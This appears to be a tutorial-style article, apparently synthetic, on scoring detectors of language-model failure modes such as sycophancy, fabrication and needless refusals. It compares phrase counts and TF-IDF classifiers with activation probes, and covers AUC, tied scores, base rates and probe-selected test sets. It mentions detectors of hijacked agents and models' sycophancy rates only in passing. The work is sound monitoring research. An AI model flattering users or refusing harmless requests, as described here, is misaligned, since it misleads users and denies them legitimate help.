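# Lexical baselines and learned probes for detecting language-model behaviours

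## What is being compared, and how detectors are scored

Language models show several recognisable kinds of unwanted behaviour, called failure modes, such as flattering users, inventing facts and refusing harmless requests. Researchers can look for a failure mode in the text of a response by counting phrases, bullet points or words. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. A probe has more information to draw on, but it requires access to the model's internals, and it may score highly by detecting only the wording that tends to accompany the behaviour. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the probe with a detector that uses wording alone.

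Suppose a team has 10,000 responses from a chat model but can review only a few hundred, so it wants to read the sycophantic ones first. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessive flattery or agreement with a user, usually at the expense of truth. One engineer lists flattering phrases and sorts the responses by how often those phrases occur. Another trains a probe on labelled examples and sorts the responses by the probe's scores. The team needs a way to tell which ranking is better, and whether the difference justifies the extra work of labelling and training.

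### Detectors that use only the text

A surface feature is a number computed from the text alone, such as the phrase rate computed from the phrase list. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of stock expressions in model prose, distinguishes two versions of this rate: the share of responses that contain a pattern and the number of occurrences per thousand words. The share describes a whole collection, and for a single response it shows only whether the pattern is present. Occurrences per thousand words give each response a graded score, so the team can sort responses by it. A raw count is riskier because a longer response has more chances to contain any given phrase.

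A formatting count is a tally of layout marks such as bullets, headings, bold text or line breaks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of what preference models reward, measured length as the number of tokens (the word pieces a model processes) and recorded structure as a yes-or-no flag for list formatting.

Any detector that uses only surface features is a lexical baseline. People write some of these by hand, like the phrase list; others they fit to labelled examples. The standard fitted one is the TF-IDF classifier, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. For a term $t$ in document $d$, a common form of the weight is

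$$\text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)},$$

where tf is how often the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and df is the number of documents that contain the term. Words found everywhere get a weight near zero. A linear classifier then learns one coefficient per term and adds up the weighted terms. Nobody has to guess the telltale phrases in advance, which makes this a much tougher baseline than a hand-written list. Its weakness is word order. "You are right, I was wrong" and "you are wrong, I was right" contain exactly the same words, so a classifier on single words gives them the same score; one that also counts word pairs can separate them.

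Context is a harder problem for any detector that uses only the response. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of praise for correct simple arithmetic, which is appropriate for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. A phrase list gives the same praise the same score in both cases.

### Detectors that use the model's activations

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 2,048 entries. A learned probe is a small classifier fitted to these vectors. Much of the research uses one of two simple kinds of probe.

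The first is a difference of means. Take the average activation $\bar a^{+}$ over examples that show the behaviour and the average $\bar a^{-}$ over examples that do not. The direction from one average to the other, scaled to length one, is the probe, and the score of a new text with activation $a$ is its projection onto that direction:

$$s(a)=\left\langle a,\ \frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{\lVert \bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}\rVert}\right\rangle .$$

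This needs no training loop. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built such a direction from ten labelled pairs to detect breaches of written rules.

A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ by minimising its errors on labelled activations $h$. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) writes it for sycophancy as

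$$p(\text{sycophantic})=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both probes amount to a weighted sum of activations and differ in how they arrive at the weights.

The formulas don't show which tokens a probe reads or how the conversations were labelled, and both choices matter. Baez and colleagues took the activation at the final end-of-turn token of each conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations where real harm was possible. They tried six ways of combining tokens and found that using the last token alone did consistently poorly. Baez and colleagues had GPT-5 label their conversations, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of 100, so some of a detector's apparent errors on such data may be errors in the labels.

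A third kind of detector, the LLM judge, is a language model prompted to read a response and decide whether it shows the failure mode. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used two Gemini 2.5 models this way, with definitions and examples of sycophancy in the prompt. Like a lexical baseline, a judge works only from text, but it can use meaning and context as well as word counts. It also needs far more compute than a probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimate the difference at about six orders of magnitude, since their probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. Judges can also be biased. In the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM evaluators preferred the more sycophantic of two responses roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

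### AUC, computed by hand

Most of the literature compares these detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area has an equivalent definition that is easier to think with. Pair every positive case with every negative case and count how often the positive one scores higher. Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, write this as

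$$\text{AUC}=\frac{n_c+\tfrac12 n_e}{n_1 n_0},$$

with $n_1$ positives, $n_0$ negatives, $n_c$ correctly ordered pairs and $n_e$ tied pairs. A tie earns half a point, which is what a coin toss would earn on average.

Take seven responses from the team's pile, scored by flattering phrases per thousand words. The three sycophantic ones score 9, 4 and 0. The last endorses the user's mistake without a word of praise, so the list misses it entirely. The four others score 5, 2, 1 and 0, where the 5 is warm praise that the user had earned. That makes twelve pairs:

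| Sycophantic response | against 5 | against 2 | against 1 | against 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| scores 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Seven pairs are in the right order, four are in the wrong order and one is tied. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 7.5/12, or 0.625. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. A detector that gives every response the same score also gets 0.5, because every pair is tied. Detecting a behaviour by a phrase that most responses lack causes a milder form of this problem, because many pairs are tied.

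AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.625 if the top response scored 900 instead of 9. This means a detector that outputs phrases per thousand words can be compared with one that outputs a projection in activation space, without rescaling either. In a real example, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested several ways of detecting excessive praise against human annotations. Their own measure, which takes into account who the user is and how good the user's contribution was, reached an AUC of 0.919, while a GPT-5.4 judge reached 0.700.

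### What AUC leaves out

A detector in use needs a threshold, but AUC does not indicate where to set it. Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a classifier fine-tuned to flag unsafe text), on regulatory cases. It ordered the cases well, with an AUC of 0.908, but at the threshold it shipped with, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.158. Resetting the threshold with only ten labelled pairs from the new domain raised F1 to 0.804.

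AUC also ignores the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. The reviewers feel the base rate directly, because it governs precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive. If the base rate is $p$, and a detector catches a share $r$ of the positives and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the negatives (its false positive rate), then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

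*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 68% of positives and wrongly flags 4% of negatives. Its ROC curve is the same however common positives are, but 94 of every 100 flags are correct when half of all cases are positive, and fewer than 48 are correct when one case in twenty is.

If 2% of the team's pile, or 200 responses, is sycophantic, then at those rates the detector flags 136 of them along with 392 harmless ones, for a precision of about 26%. Reviewers would find about one sycophantic response in every four flagged, compared with one in fifty if they read at random. This makes the detector good for sorting a reading pile, but it would be terrible for cutting off users automatically because about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

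Published detectors can also raise many false alerts when the behaviour they detect is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them. Of the detectors in that comparison, only the TF-IDF classifier kept its precision above 0.5 at that attack rate. McKenzie and colleagues found their probe comparable to medium-sized language models by AUC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model baseline caught 55%.

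The choice of negatives also affects a detector's score. In the study of hijacked agents, several of the detectors flagged deliberately difficult negatives more often than ordinary harmless runs, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which negatives were used. AUC also depends on the negatives, because it is calculated by comparing pairs of one positive and one negative. This dependence becomes a serious problem when one of the detectors being compared helped to choose the cases.

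### Two tasks that go by the name of ranking

"Ranking failure modes" can mean ordering responses by how likely each is to show one particular failure mode. This is the team's task, and AUC suits it.

The phrase can also mean ordering the failure modes themselves, such as by how common they are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar comparison when it looked at how rates of sycophancy varied with the topic on which people sought guidance. Vennemeyer and colleagues report excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions. These comparisons use rates, and a detector that orders responses well can still estimate rates badly.

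Suppose sycophancy occurs in 2% of responses and fabrication in 5%. The detector from the last example catches 68% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, so it flags 5.3% of all responses. A cautious phrase list for fabrication that catches 20% of cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest flags 1.5% of all responses. Ranking the two failure modes by flags puts sycophancy well ahead, even though fabrication is two and a half times as common. Correcting this requires an estimate of each detector's error rates, which AUC does not provide.

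Failure modes can also be ranked by how well a given feature detects each of them. A list of apologetic phrases may do well on refusals and badly on fabrication, since an invented citation looks much like a real one. Such a ranking describes the feature, not how common or serious each failure mode is. It also depends heavily on how finely the failure modes are divided. Baez and colleagues split sycophancy into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions, which revealed differences that a single AUC for sycophancy would have hidden. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the factual kind scored an AUC of 0.91 on its own kind and 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the corresponding figures were 0.98 and 0.91.

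### Why run a lexical baseline

A lexical baseline may be good enough to use. It runs on any text, including responses from models whose activations outsiders cannot obtain, and a reviewer can see which phrase made a response rank highly. If it sorts the team's responses as well as the probe does, the team has little reason to build the probe. When the two tie, the better choice is whichever is easier to run and maintain, provided that the tie holds at the threshold and base rate the team will face in practice.

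Researchers also run lexical baselines as a control, to test the claim that a probe detects more than wording. Activations encode the words of the text, so a probe could reach a high AUC by responding to "absolutely" and similar words. Sadhu and colleagues state the claim under test as $I(a(x);Y\mid S(x))>0$, meaning that the activations $a(x)$ still carry information about the label $Y$ once the surface of the text $S(x)$ is known.

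A tie here leaves the claim unsupported but does not refute it. If the wording almost determines the label, the baseline is close to perfect and a probe has little room to do better. Two detectors with equal AUCs may also be getting different cases right, and equal averages can hide large differences between datasets. Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on eleven datasets, leaving each out of the calibration in turn. The probe and a TF-IDF classifier both had a mean AUC of 0.728, but the probe scored 0.783 to the classifier's 0.523 on a set of regulatory cases, and 0.549 to the classifier's 0.865 on a set of legal questions.

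They keep the probe anyway, arguing that it takes little compute, has no trained parameters and is easy to refit when the monitored model changes. This is a fair argument for preferring it to guard models with billions of parameters, but a weaker one for preferring it to the TF-IDF classifier, which also takes little compute and is quick to refit.

The gap in accuracy between a probe and a text classifier also needs careful interpretation. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of a TF-IDF classifier from that of a probe for each of four models. For Llama-8B, the probe leads by about 15 percentage points, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model encodes sycophancy internally. This is plausible, but the lead is over only one text classifier, and one sensitive to word order or context might close part of it. For Falcon-H1R, the probe is consistently less accurate than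 the text classifier. The paper suggests that the signal is in components the probes could not reach, but a badly fitted probe would produce the same result.

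## Why features that are mostly zero cannot rank cases

A probe can have a large lead over a text detector because the detector is weak, and a detector based on a phrase that most responses lack is among the easiest to beat. Many phrase rates, including some rates of hedging and politeness in sycophancy data, are zero-inflated, meaning that they equal zero in most cases. All responses that lack the phrase tie at zero, and dividing by length does not separate them.

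### The AUC of a rare phrase

Let $p_1$ be the share of positive cases in which the feature is above zero, and $p_0$ the same share among negatives. Now draw one positive and one negative at random. With probability $p_1(1-p_0)$ only the positive contains the phrase, and the pair earns a full point. With probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_0)$ neither contains it, and the tie earns half a point. With probability $p_1p_0$ both contain it, so the counts decide, and the average credit is $A$, the AUC among pairs of this sort. When only the negative contains the phrase, the pair earns nothing. Adding these up gives

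$$\text{AUC}=p_1(1-p_0)+\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1-p_0)+p_1p_0A,$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\frac{p_1-p_0}{2}+p_1p_0\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

If the counts order the last group no better than chance, then $A=\tfrac12$ and the AUC is $\tfrac12+(p_1-p_0)/2$. If the phrase never occurs in a negative, then $p_0=0$ and the AUC is $\tfrac12+p_1/2$, which is the highest possible for any feature that is above zero in a share $p_1$ of positives.

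Suppose a phrase occurs in 12% of failures and 2% of other responses, and the detector records only whether it is there.

| Which response contains the phrase | Share of pairs | Credit | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the failure | 0.1176 | 1 | 0.1176 |
| Neither | 0.8624 | ½ | 0.4312 |
| Both | 0.0024 | ½ | 0.0012 |
| Only the other response | 0.0176 | 0 | 0 |

The AUC is 0.55, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the half credit given to pairs in which neither response contains the phrase. Removing every false hit would raise it only to 0.56. Counting occurrences would add at most 0.0012, and only if the counts perfectly ordered the pairs in the third row, where both responses contain the phrase. To reach 0.80 with no false hits, a phrase would have to occur in 60% of failures, and few fixed phrases are that common in any kind of text.

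An AUC of 0.55 understates the phrase's reliability. Gneiting and Walz relate AUC to Somers' D, an older statistic equal to the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones. AUC equals $(D+1)/2$, and here $D$ is 0.10, the difference between 12% and 2%. The Gamma index has the same numerator but divides by the untied pairs only. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (Jaskowiak, Costa and Campello, 2020) shows that Gamma and AUC are equivalent when there are no ties. With a rare phrase they differ widely. Gamma is 0.74 in the example because the phrase puts 87% of the untied pairs in the right order, but only 13.5% of all pairs are untied.

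### Good for finding, bad for ranking

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are failures, and the phrase occurs in 120 of the failures and 180 of the other responses. Of the 300 responses with the phrase, 40% are failures, which is four times the base rate of 10%. The remaining 9,700 responses contain 880 failures, or 9.1%. None of them contains the phrase, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which of them to read first.

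How useful this detector is depends on how many responses the team can read. If the team has time for 300, the detector finds 120 failures, while random reading would find 30. If it has time for 3,000, the detector finds about 365, while random reading would find 300. AUC averages over the whole list, where most responses have tied scores.

A detector with graded scores can have a higher AUC than the phrase and still find fewer failures at the top of its list. If a graded detector's scores follow normal curves of equal spread for failures and for other responses, and its AUC is 0.55, the same as the phrase's, it catches about 3% of failures when it wrongly flags 2% of other responses. The phrase catches 12% at that point, and the graded detector would need an AUC of about 0.73 to match it. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 would be 0.15 above the phrase, but its top 300 responses would contain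 only about 100 failures, 20 fewer than the phrase finds. Real probe scores may not follow normal curves, but the example shows that a much higher AUC doesn't settle which detector a review team should use.

Other summary figures can make the same phrase look much stronger. For example, its odds ratio is 6.7, meaning the odds of the phrase appearing in failures are 6.7 times the odds in other responses. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio*, a simulation study of clinical prediction, argues that odds ratios alone mislead readers about predictive performance and recommends adding measures such as AUC and balanced accuracy. Those measures help a reader who would overrate the phrase because of its odds ratio. But for a feature that is only present or absent, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives not flagged, equals the AUC. Both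 are 0.55 for this phrase, and neither shows its 40% precision.

### How software treats ties

The half point for a tie is a convention, and not all software follows it. Muschelli (2019) shows in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that, with half credit for ties, the AUC of a binary feature is the average of its sensitivity (the share of positives that have the feature) and specificity (the share of negatives that lack it). If ties earn nothing, AUC is the product of the two. In his example, 50 of 85 positives have the feature and 52 of 84 negatives lack it, so AUC is 0.604 with half credit and 0.364 without. For the phrase in 12% of failures, the two figures are 0.55 and 0.12.

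Muschelli ran his example through common statistical software. Four R packages, Python's scikit-learn and SAS all gave an AUC of 0.604. In Stata, `roctab` gave 0.604 and `rocreg` gave 0.364. One of the R packages, fbroc, printed 0.604 but by default drew the curve whose area is 0.364. Muschelli also built a four-level version of the feature, much as a researcher might replace "present" with a count. With half credit, the AUC barely changed, even though the new version had more thresholds.

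For discrete features, Muschelli prefers to give ties no credit, because half credit draws a straight line between the few points a detector can reach and so suggests thresholds that do not exist. He is right that no setting lets a present-or-absent phrase catch half of all failures. But his convention creates a worse problem when comparing a phrase with a probe. A fair coin would get an AUC of 0.25 and a constant would get zero, so features that carry no information would look like detectors that rank cases in the wrong order. Half credit keeps chance at 0.5 for every feature. Under either convention, his request that authors state how they handled ties is easy to meet.

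A third treatment of ties is a mistake. A script may sort the responses by score and update the curve after each one, but many sorting routines leave tied items in file order. If the file lists all the failures first, every tied pair counts as correct and the phrase gets an AUC of 0.98. If the failures come last, every tied pair counts as wrong and the same scores give an AUC of 0.12. A reader can catch the inflated figure with the formula above, which gives a phrase found in 12% of failures an AUC of at most 0.56.

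This happens in published code. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on the task of spotting defects in products and crimes in video. Such a model typically answers yes or no, or gives a rating, and large numbers of inputs receive the same answer. They inspected the released evaluation code of four benchmarks and found that the code for UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, steps through tied frames one by one. If $\tau$ is the share of positive–negative pairs that are tied, the order of the file can move the result anywhere between

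$$\text{AUC}-\frac{\tau}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{AUC}+\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Across four models and seven answer formats on UCF-Crime, $\tau$ averaged 31.32%, so the most and least favourable orders gave scores about 31 points apart. A shuffled file would give a score near the middle of that range. When Song and Lee scored the same outputs by the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, few ties remained and the span fell to 0.23 points. For the phrase in the example, $\tau$ is 86%.

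Switching from AUC to a measure based on precision brings its own version of the problem. Average precision takes the precision at each distinct score and weights it by the share of positives gained there. For the phrase, the first 12% of failures come at a precision of 0.40, and the other 88% come only when the detector flags everything, at 0.10:

$$0.12\times0.40+0.88\times0.10=0.136.$$

Random order would give about 0.10. Some software instead joins the precision–recall points with straight lines and measures the area beneath, starting from an assumed precision of 1 when nothing has been caught. The same phrase then gets

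$$0.12\times\frac{1+0.40}{2}+0.88\times\frac{0.40+0.10}{2}=0.304,$$

more than double, with most of the gain coming from precision values that no threshold attains. Song and Lee found a case where this choice changed the winner. One model's yes-or-no answers about violent video had an average precision of 50.66% and a trapezoidal area of 74.06%, although no threshold that flagged anything reached a precision above 52.23%. Scores built from the same model's answer probabilities got 70.25% and 70.63%. By average precision the graded scores win easily, and by trapezoidal area they lose to the yes-or-no answers. A lexical baseline made of rare phrases would enjoy the same undeserved boost.

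### Infinite effects and zero counts

Some researchers summarise a feature by an effect size instead. The usual one is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which fails when the standard deviation is zero. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a toolkit for examining reward models, which score responses during a chatbot's training. One component tests whether a surface trait, such as length or repetition, raises a reward model's scores by comparing scores on pairs of responses. The default test for repetition had only one pair, and therefore no spread, so the toolkit reported an infinite effect for both reward models in the study.

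Nadaf labels the infinities as artefacts and calls the checks diagnostic rather than statistical. The finite numbers beside them are nearly as suspect. The effects for sycophancy, −5.82 and −11.92, are based on only two pairs each. He proposes using 10 to 30 times as many pairs and reporting bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data many times and recomputing the result each time.

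More data would solve the problem with the repetition check, but at moderate sample sizes a rare phrase can make both parts of the fix fail. If a phrase occurs in 2% of ordinary responses, a sample of twenty contains no instance of it about two times in three. Scaling an effect size by the spread among those twenty responses then means dividing by zero. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample of twenty zeros is also all zeros, so the interval for the phrase rate runs from zero to zero.

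An exact bound is more honest. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no hits in 200 responses is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p\approx0.015$, so after 0 hits in 200 the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 1.5%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of responses.)

Ranking failure modes by phrase rate can mislead a team when the phrase is rare. Suppose an apologetic phrase appears in 2 of 200 needless refusals and in none of 200 fabrications. The measured rates would be 1% and 0%, but the true rates could easily be the same, because a phrase with a true rate of 1% is absent from a sample of 200 about 13% of the time. To show that the rate among fabrications is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 fabrications, none containing the phrase. In a ranking of a dozen failure modes, the order of those near the bottom will often be due to chance.

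### Remedies, tried on the same phrase

A paper should at least report coverage (the share of responses in which the feature is above zero) and the share of tied pairs. In the example these are 3% and 86%, which let readers interpret the AUC of 0.55, though reporting them does not improve the feature itself.

It also helps to know what produced the zeros. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a study in which radiologists looked for abnormalities in CT scans of the colon. They gave no confidence score to patients in whom they saw nothing, so the study's statistician entered zeros, which harmed the AUC analysis. A patient without a polyp could get a zero because the colon looked normal, or a real score because the radiologist noticed something and correctly judged it harmless. Phrase counts mix cases in a similar way. A response that scores zero may contain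 no flattery, may flatter in words missing from the list, or may be a one-line answer too short to flatter. Reading a few dozen zero cases will usually show which is most common.

Precision and recall are the most useful figures for a single phrase. "Flags 3% of responses, is right 40% of the time, and catches 12% of failures" is a fair description of the rule, and a team can act on it. The base rate should be reported too, because precision depends on it. These figures imply that 10% of responses are failures. If only 2% were, the same phrase would be right 11% of the time.

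Pooling many phrases into one score improves the ranking because fewer responses score zero. Suppose ten phrases each appear in 12% of failures and 2% of other responses, independently of one another. At least one appears in 72% of failures and 18% of other responses, and the number of different phrases present has an AUC of about 0.80. The independence assumption is optimistic, however. If all ten tend to appear in the same effusive responses, pooling adds few responses with nonzero scores, and if they always occur together, the AUC stays at 0.55, the same as for a single phrase.

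Adding a bad phrase can also sharply reduce precision while barely changing AUC. Suppose a second phrase, independent of the original, occurs in 10% of failures and 10% of everything else. A rule that flags either phrase has an AUC of 0.545, compared with 0.55 for the original alone, but its precision at a 10% base rate falls from 40% to 16%. Weighting the phrases by how well each separates the labels, as a TF-IDF classifier does, fixes this.

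Two-part models usually use one model for the probability that a quantity is above zero and another for its average when it is (*Logs with zeros?*, 2022). *A Class of Models for Large Zero-inflated Spatial Data* (2023) divides them into hurdle and mixture models. In a hurdle model, every zero comes from the part that models occurrence. In a mixture model, zeros can also come from the part that models amounts. This suits a phrase list, because a flattering response can still happen to contain none of the listed phrases.

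Neither version improves the ranking much when the phrase is rare. Responses without the phrase all still get the same predicted value, and the amounts can add at most the 0.0012 found earlier. The method is valuable for features that are often above zero, such as bullet points. Suppose bullets appear in 80% of failures and 70% of other responses, but failures that have bullets tend to have fewer of them, so that $A=0.41$. The two effects cancel, and the AUC of the bullet count is 0.50. A two-part model would recover both effects, and a detector built on it could use them.

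However, *Logs with zeros?* warns that estimates from the second part do not generally give the causal effect of a treatment on cases that were positive all along. Imagine that a developer edits a model's instructions and the share of responses with flattering phrases falls from 12% to 4%. The flattering responses that remain may be those that were most effusive to begin with. The average number of phrases per flattering response would then rise, even if no single response had become more flattering.

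The standard Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses the same pair counting as AUC, so many tied zeros can make it less sensitive too. *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros* (2021) applied a version modified for data with many zeros to counts of gut bacteria, where many kinds are absent from many samples. At the 5% level, the modified test found four genera that the standard test missed, while the standard test alone found one other. So a phrase that shows no significant difference in the standard test may still differ between failures and other responses, but detecting that difference does not rank the individual responses.

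### Comparing such a feature with a probe

Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.68 for a probe and 0.55 for a phrase that occurs in 12% of failures. A phrase that rare cannot score above 0.56, even if it never appears in other responses, so the probe would have beaten any phrase with that frequency. Many other detectors could do the same. Response length would if failures ran somewhat longer than other responses, because length varies from one response to the next and can therefore order nearly every pair. The result shows that the phrase is rare, which a simple count would also have shown, and leaves open whether the probe detects anything beyond wording.

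A fairer baseline would give most responses different scores, as a fitted text classifier does. The phrase can still be compared with the probe by taking the 3% of responses that the probe scores highest and checking whether more than 40% are failures. Another test is to compute the probe's AUC among the responses that lack the phrase. A high AUC there would show that the probe adds information beyond this phrase, but not beyond the text as a whole, since those responses contain many other words.

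A feature with an AUC near 0.5 can still carry information. Jaskowiak and colleagues note that classifiers which are not random can also have an AUC of about 0.5, and the bullet points above give an example. Song and Lee measured how much information ties can hide. On VisA, a set of product images, yes-or-no answers had an average AUC of 58.44%, which seems to suggest almost no ability to detect defects. Scores computed from the probabilities behind those same answers reached 81.06%. Even among inputs that received the answer "no", the probabilities separated anomalies from normal cases with an AUC between 71.3% and 89.4%, depending on the model and benchmark. Across answer formats, using the probabilities only to break ties recovered at least 95% of the average gap in AUC on every benchmark.

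Breaking ties improves the ranking only if the tie-breaker carries information about the label. When Song and Lee ran one model at higher numerical precision, the number of distinct scores on UCF-Crime rose from 137 to 65,885, but the AUC rose only from 85.26% to 85.27%. A phrase count has no underlying probabilities to recover, so a lexical baseline has to get that information from the rest of the response.

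## What happens to AUC when the probe chose the cases

A test can be unfair to a baseline if the probe helped choose the responses, even if the baseline gives nearly every response its own score. Labelling takes reviewers' time, so a team may send them only the responses that its probe scores highest, then use the same labels to measure the probe. These responses form a probe-selected set, which is a set of cases that someone labelled or kept because of their probe scores. This selection can greatly raise or lower the probe's AUC, depending on what the team does with the cases it leaves out.

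Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are failures, and a probe gives each response a high, middle or low score.

| | High | Middle | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Other responses | 90 | 270 | 540 | 900 |

A high-scoring failure beats the 90% of other responses with lower scores and ties with the remaining 10%, so it earns 0.95 of a point on average. A middle-scoring failure earns 0.75 and a low-scoring one 0.30. The probe's true AUC is therefore

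$$0.6\times0.95+0.3\times0.75+0.1\times0.30=0.825.$$

The lexical baseline checks for a phrase that occurs in 50% of failures and 10% of other responses. Within each group, the phrase is equally common at every probe score. The baseline's AUC is 0.70, so the probe's true AUC is 0.125 higher.

### How selection changes the result

Suppose the team keeps only the 150 high-scoring responses and labels them all correctly. These responses all have the same probe score, so the probe's AUC drops to 0.50. The phrase still occurs in half of the failures and a tenth of the others, so its AUC stays at 0.70 and it appears to be the better detector. This effect is called range restriction. AUC can't measure how well a detector separates high from low when only the high end is left. A probe with finer scores would still partly rank the 150, but its AUC would usually understate how good it is.

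The two figures correctly measure how well the detectors rank responses that the probe has already flagged. That is the right measure for a team choosing a second filter to run after the probe, and this phrase would be a decent choice. The figures don't measure how the two detectors compare on ordinary responses.

Now suppose the reviewers label the same 150 responses, but the team tests on all 1,000 and counts every unlabelled response as harmless. This counts the 40 failures with middle or low scores as negatives. The 60 remaining positives all have high scores, so each scores higher than 850 of the 940 supposed negatives and ties with the other 90, giving the probe an AUC of 0.952. The phrase's AUC falls to 0.691, because 20 of those 40 failures contain it and now count as false positives. The probe's lead more than doubles, to 0.261.

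The AUC of 0.952 is almost worthless as evidence. A probe that assigned its high scores at random would send 150 responses to the reviewers, who would find about 15 failures among them. If the team again counted every other response as harmless, the random probe would get an AUC of 0.93.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. Patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive test, which may be invasive or expensive (Arifin and Yusof, 2022, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*). Analysts often drop the unverified patients, which distorts the results differently from assuming that they are healthy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75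 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 91% of disease cases and correctly clears 58% of healthy people. Scaling the biopsy results up to the full size of each group changes these figures to 57% and 91%, so they almost swap.

A team may instead use extreme-group selection, dropping the middle scorers, perhaps because it expects them to be ambiguous and wants a clean test. The remaining set has 60 high and 10 low scorers among the failures, and 90 high and 540 low among the others. The probe's AUC rises to 0.857, while the phrase's stays at 0.70. The probe gains because many of the pairs it could not order, or ordered wrongly, involved a middle scorer, and the team will still have to handle those responses in use.

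### When the phrase and the probe overlap

The phrase's AUC barely changed in these examples because the phrase was independent of the probe's score within each label. Such independence is unlikely in practice, since a probe may well respond to the same phrase. Suppose instead that the phrase occurs in 40 of the 60 high-scoring failures, 9 of the 30 middle ones and 1 of the 10 low ones. Among the other responses, it occurs in 27 of the high scorers, 36 of the middle and 27 of the low. The totals are the same as before, so its true AUC is still 0.70.

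| Cases in the test | Probe | Independent phrase | Overlapping phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, correctly labelled | 0.825 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| High scorers only | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Unlabelled cases counted as harmless | 0.952 | 0.691 | 0.780 |
| Middle scorers dropped | 0.857 | 0.700 | 0.750 |

The overlapping phrase's AUC rises when the team counts unlabelled cases as harmless, because most of the failures that reached the reviewers contain the phrase. It also rises when the team drops cases with middling probe scores. The probe's own AUC goes up in that case too, but its lead over the phrase shrinks to 0.107, which is less than its true lead.

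Selecting high scorers could raise or lower the phrase's AUC. If the phrase correlated with the probe only among failures, its AUC among high scorers would be 0.783, and if it did so only among the other responses, 0.60. In the table the two effects nearly cancel. So a probe-selected set doesn't always favour the probe, and a reader can't correct the comparison by subtracting a few points from the probe's AUC.

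The same thing happens when a word list chooses the cases. In *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined a pool of 2,000 sentences in five languages for testing a dictionary that scores text for grievance, one of the warning signs threat analysts look for. Half of the sentences had dictionary scores of at least 0.30. The other half was labelled "random", but all of its sentences scored below 0.05. The dictionary's AUC, averaged over kinds of grievance, was 0.686 in the first half and 0.500 in the second.

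The 0.500 is again a result of range restriction, and Tian and Rizoiu describe the value as a floor fixed by construction. It does not show that the dictionary is useless on ordinary text. The dictionary did miss a good deal, since reviewers had marked at least one of its 22 themes in 228 of the 1,000 low-scoring sentences. Its AUC for the whole pool was 0.642, but that depends on the half-and-half mixture. Tian and Rizoiu argue that a score over an arbitrary mixture does not estimate any well-defined quantity. For their own benchmark, they drew one group of sentences at random before running any dictionary, and used only that group to estimate how common grievance is.

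### When the probe supplied the list of failure modes

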